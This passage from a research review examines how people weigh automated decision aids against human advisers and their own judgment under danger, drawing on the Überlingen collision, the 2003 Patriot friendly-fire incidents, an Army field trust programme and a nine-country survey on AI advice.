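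| Loss if the convoy is attacked | Best choice after "attack" | Best choice after "clear" | How often the best choice matches the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Go | Go | 64% |
| 100 | Wait | Go | 100% |
| 200 | Wait | Wait | 36% |

When an attack would do little harm, the commander should ignore the aid's warnings. When the loss reaches 100, the commander should act on both its warnings and its "clear" results. At 200, even the 7% chance of attack that remains after a "clear" result is too high, so the convoy should wait whatever the result. The aid is equally accurate in all three cases, and the commander's trust in it need not change.

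Danger would appear to increase reliance in an experiment that compared losses of 12 and 100, but to reduce it in one that compared losses of 100 and 200. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting separately how often people follow advice to go and advice to stop.

The aid's past errors may also change how people respond to danger. *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* found that people trusted automation less after it failed during training. If Chancey and colleagues are right that trust matters more when the stakes are high, an early failure should reduce reliance more in a dangerous town than in a quiet one. This may not hold, because people in the staged fire followed a robot that had just guided them badly.

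One aid's errors can also damage trust in others. In a separate experiment by Shaw, 161 students each supervised four drones that identified targets. For some students, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Without information about each drone's accuracy, these students gave all four similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often. When they received accuracy figures in advance and feedback after each response, their ratings followed the drones' real accuracy more closely, but their performance improved only slightly. In a convoy, a bad forecast from one aid might lead the commander to reject good advice from another, unless the commander can see how accurate each aid has been.

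Finally, a wrong decision may harm someone other than the person who makes it. In the virtual capsule, participants themselves fell, and in Satterfield and colleagues' game they lost their own money. In Holbrook and colleagues' simulation, the imagined victims were other people. None of these experiments changed only who would be harmed while keeping the task the same, so comparing their results cannot show how much this matters.

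A commander in the lead vehicle shares the convoy's danger, while one at headquarters may mainly face an inquiry after an attack. If investigators would blame the commander for overruling the aid but not for following it, the commander has a personal reason to follow it even when the map gives better evidence. Deadlier attacks tend to bring more thorough inquiries, so greater danger to the convoy could increase reliance on the aid.

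## Accidents, field studies and surveys

The falls, fires and missiles in those experiments were simulated, so participants who followed the wrong source were not physically harmed. Two accidents show what trained operators did when the danger was real. In 2002 an airline crew obeyed an air traffic controller instead of an automated command. In 2003 US missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that a computer had classified as enemy missiles.

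### A controller against a collision-avoidance system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's collision-avoidance computer.

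Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and gives two kinds of alert. One warns of traffic, and the other commands a climb or a descent, which the pilots must begin within five seconds. When two aircraft with TCAS converge, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS is a decision aid because the pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. The conflicting instruction came from a controller in Zurich, who had unusual authority for a human adviser because crews must normally obey controllers.

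The aircraft were both at 36,000 feet and approaching each other at right angles.

| Seconds before the collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The crew begin to descend, and TCAS commands "climb" | TCAS commands "descend", and the captain obeys within about two seconds |
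| 33 | The copilot points out the command to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the captain obeys |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb, and the copilot points this out | |
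| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's captain was an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls. The copilot who spoke up sat behind them and had no official role on the flight. BFU suggests that the captain may have had high expectations of controllers, doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey one, or not known that the other aircraft would receive the opposite command. The investigators could not tell which of these applied.

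The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. By the time TCAS commanded a climb, they had already started down, and the controller's second instruction seemed to confirm their choice. He also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, but it was on their left. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights almost a minute before the collision, but at night nobody could judge its height by eye.

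The TCAS command to climb contained information that the controller did not have. A pilot who knew that TCAS coordinates its commands could infer that the Boeing's crew had probably just been told to descend, whereas the controller's radar did not show that descent until eight seconds before the collision. Treating the controller and TCAS as two opinions about the better direction overlooked this difference.

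The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS can reverse its commands during an encounter, but only under certain conditions. One is that the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft descended together, and the conditions for a reversal never arose.

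The Boeing's crew followed TCAS promptly, and the BFU concluded that they had reacted correctly. They died because the Tupolev's crew did not follow it. Both crews faced the same collision at the same moment, so vulnerability alone cannot explain why only one followed TCAS. The crews differed in their training and manuals, and only the Tupolev's crew had a controller telling them to do the opposite of what TCAS instructed.

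### What the rules told the crews

The BFU holds that pilots must always follow a TCAS command to climb or descend, because they have no better basis for a decision at that point. The rules in force in 2002 were less clear. International procedures let pilots use their "best judgement", and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control.

The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command. But it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions, and listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation. It gave no instructions for cases where a controller and TCAS disagreed. The Boeing crew's manual also warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command, but did not give controllers similar priority.

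The Boeing's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, though never with a controller contradicting the system. The Tupolev's crew had taken a course and practised in an aircraft on the ground, but had no simulator training. Their airline said none of its pilots had ever faced a TCAS alert in flight.

The Tupolev crew's choice was a case of disuse, but they did not necessarily distrust TCAS. A captain who believes that a controller's instructions take priority over an aid's may disregard the aid while thinking it is accurate.

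Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS commands even if a controller contradicts them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. A fixed rule makes sense here because there is no time for discussion and each crew's safety depends on what the other crew does. The rule is a weaker precedent for a convoy commander with a forecast and an adviser, because the forecast's accuracy does not depend on another driver obeying it.

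The controller's own automated aid, a visual conflict alert, was unavailable because technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode for maintenance. The alert would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, but he did not realise that it was missing. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe did receive an alert and tried to telephone him, but they could not get through. An operator who expects a warning can take the lack of one to mean that the situation is safe, even when the aid is disconnected, although the BFU does not claim that this explains why the controller missed the conflict.

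### Missile crews who accepted a wrong classification

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies objects in the air, and in 2003 its operators could let it run largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq that year, two US Patriot units each shot down a friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew in total. The system had classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It had classified the second, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

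In both cases, the classification was wrong and the crew did not stop the engagement. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes this as automation bias and traces it to decisions others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the crews' training did not cover it. The Patriot community instead emphasised reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, therefore cautions against blaming the operators too much, because they did what they had been trained to do.

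According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

It is unclear how much good evidence the crews had that the classifications were wrong. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation worried that operators were not taking in what their displays showed. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the system for telling friendly from enemy aircraft had performed very poorly. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters.

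The main remedy is training if crews ignored useful information, but if they had little information, they also need better identification equipment and communications. Similarly, people in the RoboLeader experiments accepted more wrong recommendations when the map gave them less to check. The Defense Science Board recommended better identification and more control for operators.

In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew also had their own safety to consider. Patriot units had no general air-defence role in Iraq, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. If the classification had been right, the crew could have died by holding fire. It was wrong, and their missile killed the Tornado's aircrew. The apparent threat to their own lives gave the Patriot crew a strong reason to act on the warning, but a single case cannot show that it changed their decision.

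### Why the accidents do not give an error rate

US Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion. Hawley gives the friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements (two of 11). This does not mean that the software misclassified 18% of friendly aircraft, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Suppose the software identifies every real missile but misclassifies one friendly flight in 20,000 as a missile. With 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, it will classify about 11 objects as missiles, and about two of them, almost a fifth, will be friendly aircraft. If there were as many missiles as friendly flights, only about one missile classification in 20,000 would be wrong. The Defense Science Board notes that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles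 by more than 4,000 to one.

The crews' record also differs by type of target. They were right nine of the ten times they fired at a supposed ballistic missile, and wrong the one time they fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a single level of trust in "the system" would have been too crude, which Lee and See would call a problem of specificity.

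The 11 engagements do not include any false classifications that crews caught in time. The crews' judgment would look much better if they had rejected 20 other false classifications than if they had rejected none. Überlingen has the same problem, because investigators see only the conflicts that end in a collision or a reported near miss, whether pilots follow controllers over TCAS in 1 conflict out of 100 or in 50 out of 100.

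To learn how often operators choose well, researchers would need records of every time the sources disagreed, including the times that ended safely. The BFU recommended that aircraft automatically send TCAS commands to controllers, so that controllers would know about them immediately. Researchers could also compare these messages with flight paths and controllers' instructions to count how often crews follow each source.

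Both accidents happened under great danger and time pressure, yet the operators made opposite mistakes. In each case, they followed the source their manuals or training had taught them to put first. The US security think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the Patriot accidents to a mixture of human and machine failures. That description also fits Überlingen, although TCAS itself worked as designed.

### Measuring soldiers' trust in the field

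Researchers can also measure operators' trust in the field before an accident happens. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Army programme that has collected trust measures from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The programme is part of a centre that the Department of Defense set up in 2023 to study calibrated trust. The systems include armed drones, four-legged robots with weapons, and AI mission-planning software.

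The soldiers took part in six events:

- 13 played a tabletop war game, first without robots and then with the robots that the Army might have in 2030 and 2040
- 10 watched demonstrations of drones, including explanations of their failures
- 26 used an armed drone and an armed robot in a virtual environment
- 18 took part in exercises against an opposing force with simulated munitions
- 23 used a robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises
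- 24 trained for live firing, 18 of them with a drone that dropped training rounds and six with an armed robot

The programme addresses weaknesses in the laboratory studies in several ways. Many participants used real equipment, and researchers measured their trust more than once. Eleven members of one platoon answered questions before and after training on a drone, after platoon missions and after company missions. In the virtual environment, researchers recorded reliance as well as trust. They also attached cameras and microphones to soldiers in the field, and the recordings could show whether a soldier checked a system's output or ignored it.

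The equipment sometimes failed by accident. The drone event ended when all three drones had broken, and because of a malfunction, only four of the six soldiers with the armed robot completed a round of practice. Comparing trust before and after these failures could be informative. Before the drone event, the researchers had arranged for three groups to use the drones with different levels of success.

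Mezzacappa and colleagues describe how they collected their data but do not yet report whether trust rose or fell. In their questionnaire, soldiers compare an AI system with a "battle buddy" in tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers analysed which answers went together and found four groups of questions. One group included positive statements about trust that counted against the overall score. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

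Even with a better questionnaire, most of these events would not show how soldiers resolve a conflict between sources. A soldier can distrust a drone because it might drop a weapon in the wrong place, without having to choose between its advice and someone else's. The AI planning software comes closest to the commander's problem. A useful test would record each time its plan contradicted what a soldier knew about the ground, which of the two the soldier followed, and which was right. The exercises mostly used simulated or training munitions, so they would still involve less danger than combat.

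### Advice on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied a problem like the one the Patriot crews faced by surveying roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented adults in cities.

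Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. After most test rounds, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as extensively tested or still in testing.

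The conflict was therefore between one adviser and the respondent's own judgment. Nobody had to choose between a human and an AI that disagreed.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Those rounds include ones in which the adviser agreed with them and they had no reason to switch. The advice was designed to be correct about half the time, so the adviser should have disagreed with respondents in about half the rounds, however accurate they were. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

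Human and AI advice had similar effects. People switched most often for the extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. One published regression appears to show that AI advice increased switching by 4.5 percentage points, but it includes about 10,000 rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch. If the regression counts these rounds as decisions not to switch, they would create a gap of about 4.6 points even if people followed human and AI advice equally often. The real difference is therefore probably close to zero.

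Descriptions of testing also had a small effect, increasing switching by less than two percentage points for either kind of adviser. People switched about four points more often in the harder rounds, but these always came after the easier ones, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the advice could have contributed. People who did better during practice were less likely to switch.

### What knowledge of AI changed

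Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how people's background in AI affected their use of its advice. They combined measures of familiarity, experience and factual knowledge into an index. Their model predicts these rates of switching after AI advice:

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
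| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

One interpretation of how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with some background rely on it too much, and people with the most background rely on it about the right amount.

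The switching rates alone do not support the last two claims. They include switches to correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a higher rate is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. The advice was right only about half the time, and respondents had averaged 53% in the easier practice rounds. Following the advice was therefore about as good, on average, as ignoring it, and no particular rate of switching was right.

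Horowitz and Kahn also looked at cases where switching answers corrected a mistake or created one. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. People with more background may therefore have been better at recognising good advice, as well as less ready to accept advice in general.

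The results for the highest levels of background are uncertain because few people reached them. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to 0.86, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. People with a background in AI may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they complete surveys. The researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so the survey cannot show that a training course would have the same effect.

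### What people at home can show about operators in danger

Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advisers at random, so their survey is good evidence of how descriptions of an adviser affect the public's choices. It cannot show how danger affects those choices, because every respondent heard a military story, with no safer version for comparison, and nobody faced any harm from a wrong answer.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for military personnel because there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this identification task. The accidents give a reason to doubt this. Patriot crews had learned to trust their software, and the Tupolev's crew had a manual that gave priority to controllers, whereas survey respondents had learned neither practice. Responses also varied with experience among the French pilots in Marchand and colleagues' experiment, where operational aircrew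 favoured the human controller more than students did.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest studying people who work in national security. Researchers could give the same task to air-defence crews before and after teaching them which aircraft their system tends to misclassify. This would show whether the training changes when crews follow the system's advice. The crews would be safe during the test, so it could not measure the effect of danger.
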